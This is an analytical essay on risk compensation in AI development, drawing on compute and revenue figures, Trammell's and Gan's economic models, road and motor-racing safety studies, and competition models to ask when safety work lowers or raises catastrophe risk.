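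There is better evidence for the next step, that higher revenue leads to more research. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose over the same period from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Gan cites the company's filing for its planned share sale, which shows that compute for paying customers made up no more than 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. So at least $6.5 billion went to research, model development, internal use and free users, almost three times what the company spent on all compute a year earlier.

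Sales didn't always cover the cost of this growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. Sales therefore covered about 36 percent of its operating costs that year, and outside funding had to cover most of the rest. In the first half of 2026, sales covered about 96 percent.

Even now, Anthropic may not be limited by cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If so, another billion in sales wouldn't necessarily buy it any more chips this year.

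Revenue probably matters more for how much the company can commit to spending later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes an agreement to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceXAI over terms extending into 2029. Once all the capacity is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. A year of those payments is roughly eight times its 2025 revenue, which would be hard to justify unless the company expected sales to keep growing. A safeguard that opens a large market could therefore speed up research years later by helping to justify a bigger order for chips.

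### Safety research competes for the same chips

In the short run, a successful product can slow research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Until more chips arrive, serving a new customer means taking compute from another customer or from research. When Fable launched, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra for it until the company had enough capacity.

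Safety research draws on the same pool. Gan models a developer that begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The pace of capability research is proportional to

(x × K)^½

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and K is the total amount of compute. If the developer moves 5 percentage points from capability research to safety, x falls from 50 to 45 percent and the pace falls by about 5 percent. The endpoint arrives a little over half a month later. The delay is this short partly because total compute keeps growing, so the developer makes up lost work faster later on.

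If the developer takes the compute from customers instead, every capability in the model arrives on its original date. In Gan's main scenario, raising safety's share to 14.8 percent in this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent. These percentages depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, so they are useful for comparing policies but aren't forecasts.

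Gan compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research, to see which harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. Taking it from customers hurts them immediately, while taking it from research delays the better models and extra capacity they would get later. In his calibration, taking it from research harms customers less whenever capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic says at least 73 percent of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that it is above that level, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so its research share could be lower. Anthropic estimates, from one week of rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

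Safety work that also advances capabilities complicates the calculation because it recovers some of the lost time. In one of Gan's comparisons, a regulator that must set the shares in advance, without knowing whether safety work has this side effect, could end up with a catastrophe risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Without this side effect, other uncertainties about how safety research works add at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk.

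Gan's model leaves out the product-value route because it assumes that total compute grows at a fixed rate whatever customers pay. But taking compute from customers to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent cuts the compute that serves them by more than a fifth. If revenue fell by a similar proportion, the developer could afford fewer chips later, and its capability research would slow too. Safety work that takes compute from customers may therefore delay AI more than it does in the model.

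Staff are also scarce. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, whose work presumably suffered.

Finally, money can't always buy more computing power. Suppose all developers together spend 10 percent more on it, but chip factories and power stations can supply only 2 percent more. The price rises by about 8 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.02). On Gan's square-root assumption, research across the industry then speeds up by about 1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if supply had kept up. One developer could gain more than that by outbidding the others, but they would then have less. Higher prices also give suppliers a reason to build more factories and power stations, so some of the rest of the speedup may come a few years later.

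## When do developers spend lower risk on speed?

Extra revenue can speed up any developer, but a developer chooses whether to offset a safety gain by moving faster. How much of the gain it offsets depends on its goals and on how far risk was holding it back before.

### A fixed risk tolerance

Under a fixed risk tolerance, a developer goes as fast as it can while keeping its estimated risk at one set level. Suppose the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is

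P = exp(−C/S)

where C is how capable the developer's systems are, or how widely it deploys them, and S is the amount of safety work. If the developer accepts a risk of r, it raises C until P has fallen to 1 − r. That gives

C = −S ln(1 − r)

For a risk of 10 percent, C is about 0.105 × S. The developer builds 1.05 units of capability when S is 10 and 2.11 units when S is 20, so doubling the safety work doubles capability and leaves the risk at 10 percent.

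The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed much the same rule for drivers and called it risk homeostasis. He thought that people constantly compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). In his theory, a safer car can't lower the accident rate for long. Only something that changes the risk people will accept can do that, such as a reward for driving without a crash.

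His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Drivers apparently felt less safe and took more care until they got used to the change. This is good evidence that drivers respond to perceived risk, but weaker evidence that they target a fixed level of risk, because the new arrangement presumably became less dangerous as people learned it.

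The theory also leaves open where the target level of risk comes from. The paper *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes and colleagues, traces it to the costs and benefits of cautious and dangerous behaviour. So if safety work changes what a developer can gain by taking a risk, the developer may have a reason to choose a new target.

### A developer that weighs risk against value

Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* contain a model in which the developer chooses its own level of risk. The developer maximises

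P × (C + k)

A catastrophe is worth zero, life without advanced AI is worth k, and each unit of capability adds one unit of value if no catastrophe happens. A positive k means the developer would rather have no advanced AI than a catastrophe, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case.

A little more capability raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k), and it lowers the probability of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer should keep going until the two are equal:

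1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is less than k, the developer does best by building nothing risky, and C is 0. If S is greater than k, the probability of survival is exp(−(S − k)/S).

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survives with probability 0.61. With S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and survives with probability 0.47. Doubling the safety work raises the risk of catastrophe from 39 to 53 percent.

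The developer gives up some safety because it values the gains from higher capability more. Its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas keeping capability at 1 would have raised it to only 1.56.

The offset share measures how much of the expected fall in risk the developer's response uses up:

offset share = (risk after the response − risk without a response) ÷ (risk before − risk without a response)

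If the developer had kept C at 1 when S rose to 4, the risk would have fallen from 39.35 to 22.12 percent. Instead, it rose to 52.76 percent. The offset share is therefore (52.76 − 22.12) ÷ (39.35 − 22.12), or about 178 percent. The first 100 percent cancels the safety gain, and the other 78 percent raises the risk above its original level.

The result depends on k, as the same step from S = 2 to S = 4 shows.

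| Value of life without AI (k) | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 178% |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 100% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 75% |

A developer with k = 0 considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. It behaves as if it had a fixed, reckless risk tolerance of 63 percent. Safety work improves the chance of survival only when the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, and that developer takes the largest risks of the three.

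Safety work can still raise risk when a developer cares more about the world as it is. Suppose k is 10 and S is 11, so the developer has just begun to build risky systems. It chooses C = 1 and runs a risk of 8.7 percent. One more unit of safety work would cut this to 8.0 percent if nothing else changed. But the developer responds by doubling its capability, which raises the risk to 15.4 percent. The offset share is over 1,000 percent because the extra safety work reduces risk only slightly by itself but makes the more capable system worth building.

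### The performance boundary

In the model so far, the developer can always gain by building something more capable. In practice it will reach a performance boundary, where more performance costs too much to pursue even if risk is no concern. Suppose that boundary is at C = 3, with k = 1 as before.

| Safety work (S) | C without a boundary | Survival | C with a boundary at 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
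| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Once the developer reaches the boundary, it can't turn more safety into more capability, so further safety work reduces risk. Survival follows a U shape. It is highest when AI is too dangerous to build, falls to its lowest point when the developer has just reached the boundary, and then recovers to 0.69 at S = 8.

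Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Safety improvements at first led to more flights and more accidents. Once people were flying routinely, further improvements made each flight much safer, because taking more risk could do little more than make the trip slightly cheaper and quicker.

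He doubts that the switch at the boundary is so sudden. Gaining the last bit of value usually requires a large increase in performance, and therefore in risk, so a developer would probably stop a little short of the boundary. Safety work would still lead it to go slightly further, but most of the offsetting should happen well below that point.

### Why safety work can act like a price cut

In this model the developer gives up some probability of survival in exchange for capability. Doubling S lets it have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival, so it gives up half as much for each unit of capability.

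Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If the government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper. The shopper may then buy more carrots and the same number of potatoes, or she may replace some of her potatoes with carrots. A government that wanted people to eat potatoes would have subsidised the wrong crop. Similarly, safety work meant to improve the chance of survival can make capability easier to obtain.

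This also explains why k matters. When S doubles, the developer's best choice is to double C + k. Because k is fixed, the whole increase comes from C. In the example, C + k goes from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3 while the safety work only doubles.

One commenter objected that some useful applications of AI carry no risk of existential catastrophe, whereas the survival formula, exp(−C/S), falls as soon as C rises above 0. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe. He also tried a formula in which risk starts out almost flat, P = 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the developer again offsets all safety work, so survival stays at two thirds. With k = 1, more safety work still lowers survival, but less severely than under the original formula, from 0.85 to 0.81 as S goes from 2 to 4.

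A different curve gives a different answer. Trammell writes that his results also hold for P = S/(C + S), because doubling S again halves the price of capability. But the developer's expected value is then

S × (C + k) ÷ (C + S)

which keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. The developer has no reason to stop anywhere short of the performance boundary. With k = 1 and the boundary at 3, it builds nothing risky until S passes 1, then goes straight to C = 3, and survival drops to about 0.25. After that, safety work helps without any offset: survival is 0.40 at S = 2 and 0.57 at S = 4. This is the same step that produced an offset share of 178 percent under the first formula.

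Whether a particular safety project backfires also depends on how quickly risk grows as systems become more capable, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. So showing that the project makes added capability less risky isn't enough to show that it will backfire.

### When the developer misjudges the gain

Suppose a developer always believes that there is twice as much safety work as there really is, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival falls from 0.22 to 0.17 as S rises from 2 to 4. This developer runs a much greater risk than one with accurate beliefs, but more safety work changes survival in the same direction for both.

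An error about the latest improvement has a different effect. In the next table, the developer correctly believes that S starts at 2. Safety work then raises S to 4, and the developer may or may not notice how much it has risen. As before, k is 1 and there is no performance boundary.

| What the developer believes S is now | Capability it chooses | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (it notices nothing) | 1 | 0.78 |
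| 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 (it is right) | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.17 |

Survival was 0.61 before the improvement, so the world becomes safer only if the developer notices less than half of the gain. According to Vrolix's summary, the road-safety researcher Klebelsberg argued that safety falls when people's sense of security grows more than their actual security. In Trammell's model, safety can fall even when both grow by the same amount.

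Overconfidence does reduce the probability of survival. If the safety work left S at 2 but a developer believed S had risen to 4, the developer would choose C = 3, and the probability of survival would fall from 0.61 to 0.22.

Another commenter suspected that safety researchers and AI developers differ more in their beliefs about risk than in their preferences. Trammell accepted that beliefs might matter more, but replied that this changes little if one side's estimate of the risk is always the same multiple of the other's. It changes the outcome when they disagree about how far additional safety work reduces the risk, as in the table.

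### Is there any restraint to give up?

The main objection to applying all this to AI is that risk may not be holding developers back. The commenter who doubted that developers were showing any meaningful restraint thought they might never do so, and that the world might go "approximately full steam ahead" until AI succeeded or ended in disaster. In that case, developers would not speed up in response to lower risk, and safety work would simply be good.

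Trammell's own model supports this reasoning. In the version with a performance boundary, raising S from 4 to 8 doesn't change the developer's choice, because the developer was already building everything worth building. The offset share is therefore zero.

The commenter also thought that safety work could help if developers did hold back. The main danger then might come from whichever developer believed the risk was unusually low and pressed ahead. Much technical safety work gives people a shared understanding of how large the risks are and how much each safeguard reduces them. That understanding could restrain the least worried developer, even where a plain safety improvement would have an offset share above 100 percent.

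In response, Trammell edited his introduction to say that he didn't know whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI. He was glad if most safety work informs developers about danger and does little to make dangerous systems safer, and he took the worry about compensation as a reason to keep safety work that way. But he still expected restraint to grow as AI became more powerful.

The example with a boundary shows how that could happen without anyone becoming more cautious. Suppose S is 8 and the boundary is at 3, so the developer is going as fast as it wants to. A technical advance then moves the boundary to 10. The developer raises C from 3 to 7 and stops there because of the risk, which lowers its survival probability from 0.69 to 0.42. It now has 3 units of restraint where it had none before, and it will give up some of them if safety improves again.

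This is a good objection to claims that safety work must already be backfiring, but it doesn't settle what will happen later. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that at least one developer now has some restraint it could give up.

Even where conditions favour offsetting, it may take time. Trammell expects offsetting usually to be only partial, partly because people respond to safer systems with a delay, during which risk is lower. The delay also makes offsetting hard to detect. If a developer's plans haven't changed a month after a safety paper is published, that is little evidence of what the developer will do two years later.

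### Car safety rules

Economists have studied offsetting longest in driving, where there are many accidents to count. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration and dual braking systems. To estimate how many lives these rules had saved, the economist Sam Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to project what the death rate would have been without them. He allowed for income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers and other factors.

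In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that his research assistant compared the projected death rate with the actual one and couldn't find any benefit from the car safety rules. His 1975 paper concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes a fall in deaths among people in cars and a rise among pedestrians and motorcyclists. Taken at face value, this is an offset share of about 100 percent, with much of the harm falling on people the rules did nothing to protect.

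Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on his projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If deaths would have risen faster than he projected, the rules saved lives. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasts his result with those of several researchers who found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths in cars.

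Most later estimates of offsetting were smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some offsetting, but the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths was much too small to cancel the fall in deaths among car occupants. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found "little or no evidence" of offsetting.

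So estimates from Peltzman's model range from a full offset to almost none, depending on the data and the other factors included. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests of automobile safety policies have found some offsetting but relied on aggregate data. National or state totals can't show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who began to drive differently.

### Seat belts

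Laws requiring people to wear seat belts are a cleaner test because they start on a known date. Vrolix describes two large studies that looked separately at people inside and outside cars. Harvey and Durbin used monthly British figures from 1969 to 1984, and the British law took effect in January 1983. William Evans and John Graham compared 50 American states from 1975 to 1987.

| Study | People in cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
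|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin, Britain | −23% | +7.8% | +13.4% |
| Evans and Graham, United States | about −8% | +8.7% | +14.3% |

The British figure for people in cars covers drivers only. The American figures for pedestrians and cyclists come from states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another reason.

Evans and Graham's 8 percent roughly matched engineers' predictions, so they rejected Wilde's theory that drivers return to the same level of risk. But they did find signs of offsetting in the deaths of people outside cars. Harvey and Durbin thought other factors might explain the British increases. If the increases were real, the drivers were like a developer that keeps most of the benefit of a safeguard and leaves other people with the added risk.

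Vrolix's discussion of seat belts concentrates on research that supports offsetting, so it can't show how often studies find none. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, weighed the evidence more broadly and came to a different view. He used the formula

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

where the expected change assumes that nobody alters their behaviour. The offset share is −f when the change improves safety. He put f for compulsory seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which means an offset share somewhere between 10 percent and minus 20 percent. A negative share would mean that drivers became more careful, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds them that they might crash.

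Experiments have also given mixed results. In Streff and Geller's go-kart experiment, people who began without a seat belt and then put one on drove faster. A Dutch experiment on real roads asked people who never wore belts to buckle up, and ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* reports that they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. But Evans cites a test-track study in which putting on or removing a belt produced no consistent change in speed.

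These results may be compatible. In both experiments that found an effect, people had just gone from being unprotected to protected and would have noticed the difference. But driving faster in an experiment doesn't show that the belt made anyone less safe overall. ISHN's article concludes that compensation is real but doesn't cancel the benefit of protection.

### Brakes, crossings and masks

There is stronger evidence of offsetting for antilock brakes than for seat belts. Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Evans cites a German estimate that fitting them to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Researchers then randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. Drivers with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no overall difference.

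Random assignment rules out the possibility that riskier drivers chose the safer cars. Measured by the number of crashes, the offset share was about 100 percent. Evans thought that harm had still fallen somewhat, because the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. But Vrolix describes a follow-up at the same company that found no difference in severity. The researchers also found that drivers with antilock brakes went faster, took sharper turns and more often caused someone to swerve or brake suddenly.

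In Oslo, taxis with antilock brakes drove an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. An Australian study of police crash records from 1987 to 1998 found no net change in risk, because a rise of about 36 percent in crashes where a car ran off the road offset a fall in collisions between vehicles.

The total number of crashes can stay the same even when drivers don't take more risks. In American data on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped faster than the cars following them could. That would cancel much of the benefit even if nobody drove differently.

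Evans and Herman measured a driver's response more directly. They asked people to judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters restricted the power of the driver's car in some trials and let it accelerate normally in others. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so the offset share, measured in time, was 74 percent.

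The clearest case of an offset above 100 percent in Evans's survey is the painted pedestrian crossing. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer although drivers took no more care. This looks like the false improvement in the earlier example, in which S stays at 2 and people act as if it were 4.

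Other forms of protection have little or no measured offset. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, reviews research on bicycle helmets. One experiment found no effect on speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't. A pooled analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effect. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but the compensation was "at best partial".

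Trammell thinks null results don't rule out compensation. People would surely drive more slowly if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. Drivers may also take years to learn how much safer their cars have become, and governments may raise speed limits even later, so a study that ends early could miss much of the response. Both points are reasonable, but the first doesn't help us estimate the size of the effect, and the second could be used to explain away almost any null result.

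### Motor racing

Stock-car racing avoids several problems with road data. NASCAR, the main American series, requires every driver to use the same safety equipment, the cars are similar, and officials record every race. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) analyses races from 1972 to 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal that he and Nesbit could see how the same drivers on the same tracks changed their behaviour as the cars became safer (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007).

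*Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) quotes a study that found strong evidence of more reckless driving but a fall in total injuries. The recklessness therefore offset only part of the safety gain.

Two later studies covered newer equipment. Pope and Tollison examined a rule requiring head and neck restraints for drivers. They reported more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews, according to their abstract as reproduced in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). Andrew Maness used 662 races from 1994 to 2013 to estimate that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8 percent. If that meant 3.8 percent more crashes, each 10 percent less likely to hurt the driver, injuries would fall by 6.6 percent instead of the 10 percent engineers expected, for an offset share of about 34 percent.

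The estimate for Formula One is larger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that from 1963 to 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 100 percent.

Trammell attributes the difference between racing and ordinary driving to how far safety concerns hold drivers below the speed that would be best if crashes did no harm. The gap is larger for a racing driver because going slightly faster may win the race, whereas someone driving to work saves a minute or two.

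The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Racing drivers also know far more about their cars than most motorists do, and researchers can measure their behaviour more accurately, so better information or better data may explain some of the difference. Rivalry could matter too, since a driver may speed up because others have, which is a race effect. Even in racing, where conditions unusually favour offsetting, none of these estimates shows safety equipment making drivers themselves less safe on average. Trammell's model allows offset shares well above 100 percent, but such cases seem to be rare among drivers.

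### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund (2000) proposed four conditions that make risk compensation more likely, which Vrolix sets out:

- People notice the safety measure.
- It affects them, for instance by making a task easier or making them feel safer.
- They have a reason to change their behaviour.
- They are free to change it.

These conditions explain much of the variation between the studies. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working, and they can easily go faster or follow more closely. Evans expects almost no response to the protective beams inside car doors, because most people don't know they are there. Several researchers also argue that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that protects them during a crash, because they can feel the effect of better brakes on an ordinary journey but not that of an airbag.

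The airbag evidence is mixed. Peterson and colleagues looked at insurance claims for American cars that gained airbags between 1989 and 1993. Injury claims rose relative to other cars in two of the four year-to-year comparisons, with no effect in the other two. The Formula One study, by contrast, found a stronger response from drivers when it looked only at the chance of dying once a crash had happened. Racing drivers may follow crash protection closely enough to respond to it without feeling it work.

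The four conditions also correspond roughly to parts of Trammell's model. How much S appears to have risen depends on whether developers notice a measure and feel its effects. They have a reason to change their behaviour if value is still available below the performance boundary, and they are free to change it if no outside limit applies to C. In the first example, such a limit, a rule keeping capability at 1, would have let survival rise from 0.61 to 0.78.

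An AI developer that runs its own safety tests, sets its own release dates and is holding back a valuable system would meet all four conditions. That is a reason to expect some offsetting, but we can't use the road and racing figures to estimate how much. Drivers choose their speed thousands of times and learn from minor crashes and near misses, whereas a developer may decide only a few times whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe, and has little experience for judging how much safer it has become.

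## How does competition change the effect of safety research?

If one AI developer uses a safety gain to build a more capable system, its rivals may speed up to keep pace, and the first developer may then speed up again in response. In this respect, AI developers are more like racing drivers than ordinary motorists, because a motorist who drives faster when her car has better brakes rarely makes other motorists speed up.

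The race effect can therefore amplify offsetting, but it can also operate by itself.

A small example contains both. Two developers compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Each has its own safety work, S, and avoids a catastrophe with probability exp(−C/S), as in Trammell's model of a single developer. A catastrophe at either one costs both of them everything. The first developer therefore chooses C₁ to maximise

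exp(−C₁/S₁ − C₂/S₂) × C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

If S is 2 for both developers, each builds 1 unit of capability. Now suppose a safety result that only the first developer can use raises that developer's S to 8.

| Stage | First developer's capability | Rival's capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety result | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Nobody reacts | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| Only the first developer reacts | 2.37 | 1 | 55% |
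| Both react | 2.67 | 1.33 | 63% |

The first developer's own reaction cancels about half of the safety gain. The other half disappears because the rival speeds up from 1 to 1.33 and the first developer responds by speeding up from 2.37 to 2.67. The rival had no safety gain to offset, so its acceleration is purely a race effect. The first developer's second increase happens because the race effect amplifies its offsetting. The rival is also now more likely than the first developer to cause a catastrophe, although its technology is no worse than before.

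### A breakthrough that leaves risk unchanged

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of the best-known model of this problem, the safety-performance tradeoff model. Each firm chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But firms can also use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and a firm that declines to do so may lose to a competitor that does.

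Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that this competition can eliminate the entire benefit of a breakthrough.

The two-developer example shows how. Give both developers the same S, and suppose that survival is worth b to each of them and winning the prize adds 1. Each developer now maximises the probability of survival times (its chance of winning + b). Neither can gain by changing its choice when

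C = S ÷ (2 + 4b)

and the probability that neither causes a catastrophe is then

exp(−2C/S) = exp(−1/(1 + 2b))

S has dropped out of the second formula, so doubling the safety work leaves the risk unchanged, while capability doubles. Risk depends only on b, which is low when losing the race seems almost as bad as a catastrophe. In this example, competition is the only reason for the offsetting, because a developer without a rival would already have the prize and so would build nothing risky.

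The result changes once developers reach the performance boundary, which is C = 3 in the next table. The fierce race has b = 0 and the mild race has b = 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, fierce race | Survival, fierce race | Capability, mild race | Survival, mild race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.72 |
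| 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 | 0.78 |

Fiercer competition increases the reward for trading safety for speed, so the fierce race is more dangerous than the mild one until S reaches 18. But fierce competitors also run out of caution to give up sooner, after which increases in S improve survival. When S rises from 6 to 12, survival improves from 0.37 to 0.61 in the fierce race but doesn't improve in the mild one.

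Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the full model that safety improvements may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because those companies already operate at the boundary. Where companies are somewhat careful, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk. Recklessness is still undesirable, since the fierce race in the table is never safer than the mild one.

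The boundary may also move. If a safety improvement makes researchers more likely to find new ways to raise performance, firms at the boundary will again be able to trade some of the added safety for performance. The model leaves out this possibility, but its builders expect the resulting offset to be smaller than among firms far from the boundary.

In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough can leave the world worse off, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination very unlikely in practice. In Trammell's single-developer model, the offset share could easily exceed 100 percent, so the two models have different implications for how common such cases are. One difference is that Trammell's developer gains from capability itself, whereas in a pure contest capability matters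 only relative to a rival's.

The tool also includes three cases in which safety work reduces risk even though firms compete:

- The safety insight works for less capable systems but not for more capable ones. A firm that moves to a more powerful system then loses the protection.
- Only the leader's safety improves.
- The leader is at the performance boundary and the laggard's safety improves. The leader can't respond by going faster.

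The second case isn't guaranteed to help. In the first example above, a safety result for one developer left the total risk unchanged. A large enough advantage can work better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) modelled subsidies for computing power and found that a small subsidy to one developer could make a disaster more likely. With a very large subsidy, however, other developers could hardly compete, and the subsidised developer could both win and be safe.

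### Rival states

Companies may at least agree that losing to a competitor is better than a catastrophe, but hostile governments may be less sure. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states racing to deploy a technology with military or political value.

Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, and may learn more each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures enmity,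 or how much a state minds its rival's victory.

Suppose both states are at level 2. The next table shows the chance, under the model, that the race ends in disaster. It uses the values from Stafford and colleagues' charts, where each deployment of the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. Sometimes mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both stable, because neither state wants to be the only cautious one. In those cases the table assumes, as they do, that the states settle on the safer outcome.

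| Risk each time a state deploys the powerful version | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 32% | 8.7% | 33.6% |
| 22% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, a safety improvement that cuts the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 20 percent more than doubles the chance of disaster, because both states switch to it from the weaker version. The powerful version's risk would have to fall to about 8 percent for the race to be as safe as it was before the improvement. At an enmity of 0.6, the same improvement lowers the chance of disaster from 23.1 to 21.0 percent, because both states were already using the powerful version.

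Enmity therefore changes the risk level at which safety work backfires. The more hostile states switch earlier, when the risk falls from 35 to 32 percent, and keep the benefit of every later improvement. The less hostile states are still at least as safe in every row. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that more enmity never lowers the chance of disaster, but small safety gains are more likely to help where enmity is high.

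The model also illustrates the first of the three helpful cases. Suppose the states have an enmity of 0.3 and the powerful version carries a 20 percent risk. If researchers cut the weaker version's risk from 5 to 2 percent, the states can settle on using the weaker version, and the chance of disaster falls from 21.0 to 3.5 percent. Safety work on a system that developers could substitute for a more dangerous one may therefore do more good than work on the dangerous system.

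The risk also depends on a state's position in the race. A state that is hopelessly behind may give up, and one that is level with its rival can hope to win while using a version it understands. The danger comes from a state that is behind but could still win by cutting corners. If enmity is high and the trailing state's technology is good enough to win, the race becomes safer when that state catches up. If enmity is low or the technology is not good enough, catching up makes the race more dangerous. So a technique that helps a trailing state master its technology can raise or lower the risk, even if the leader never uses it.

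Stafford and colleagues report that these findings hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when more than two states compete. But their game has three levels of knowledge, which can produce sudden jumps where real governments might change course gradually.

### How much faster do competitors go?

None of these models estimates by how many months competition speeds up AI. Gan (2026) estimates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by adding rivals to his earlier model of how a developer divides its computing power. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

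| Who decides | Compute for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

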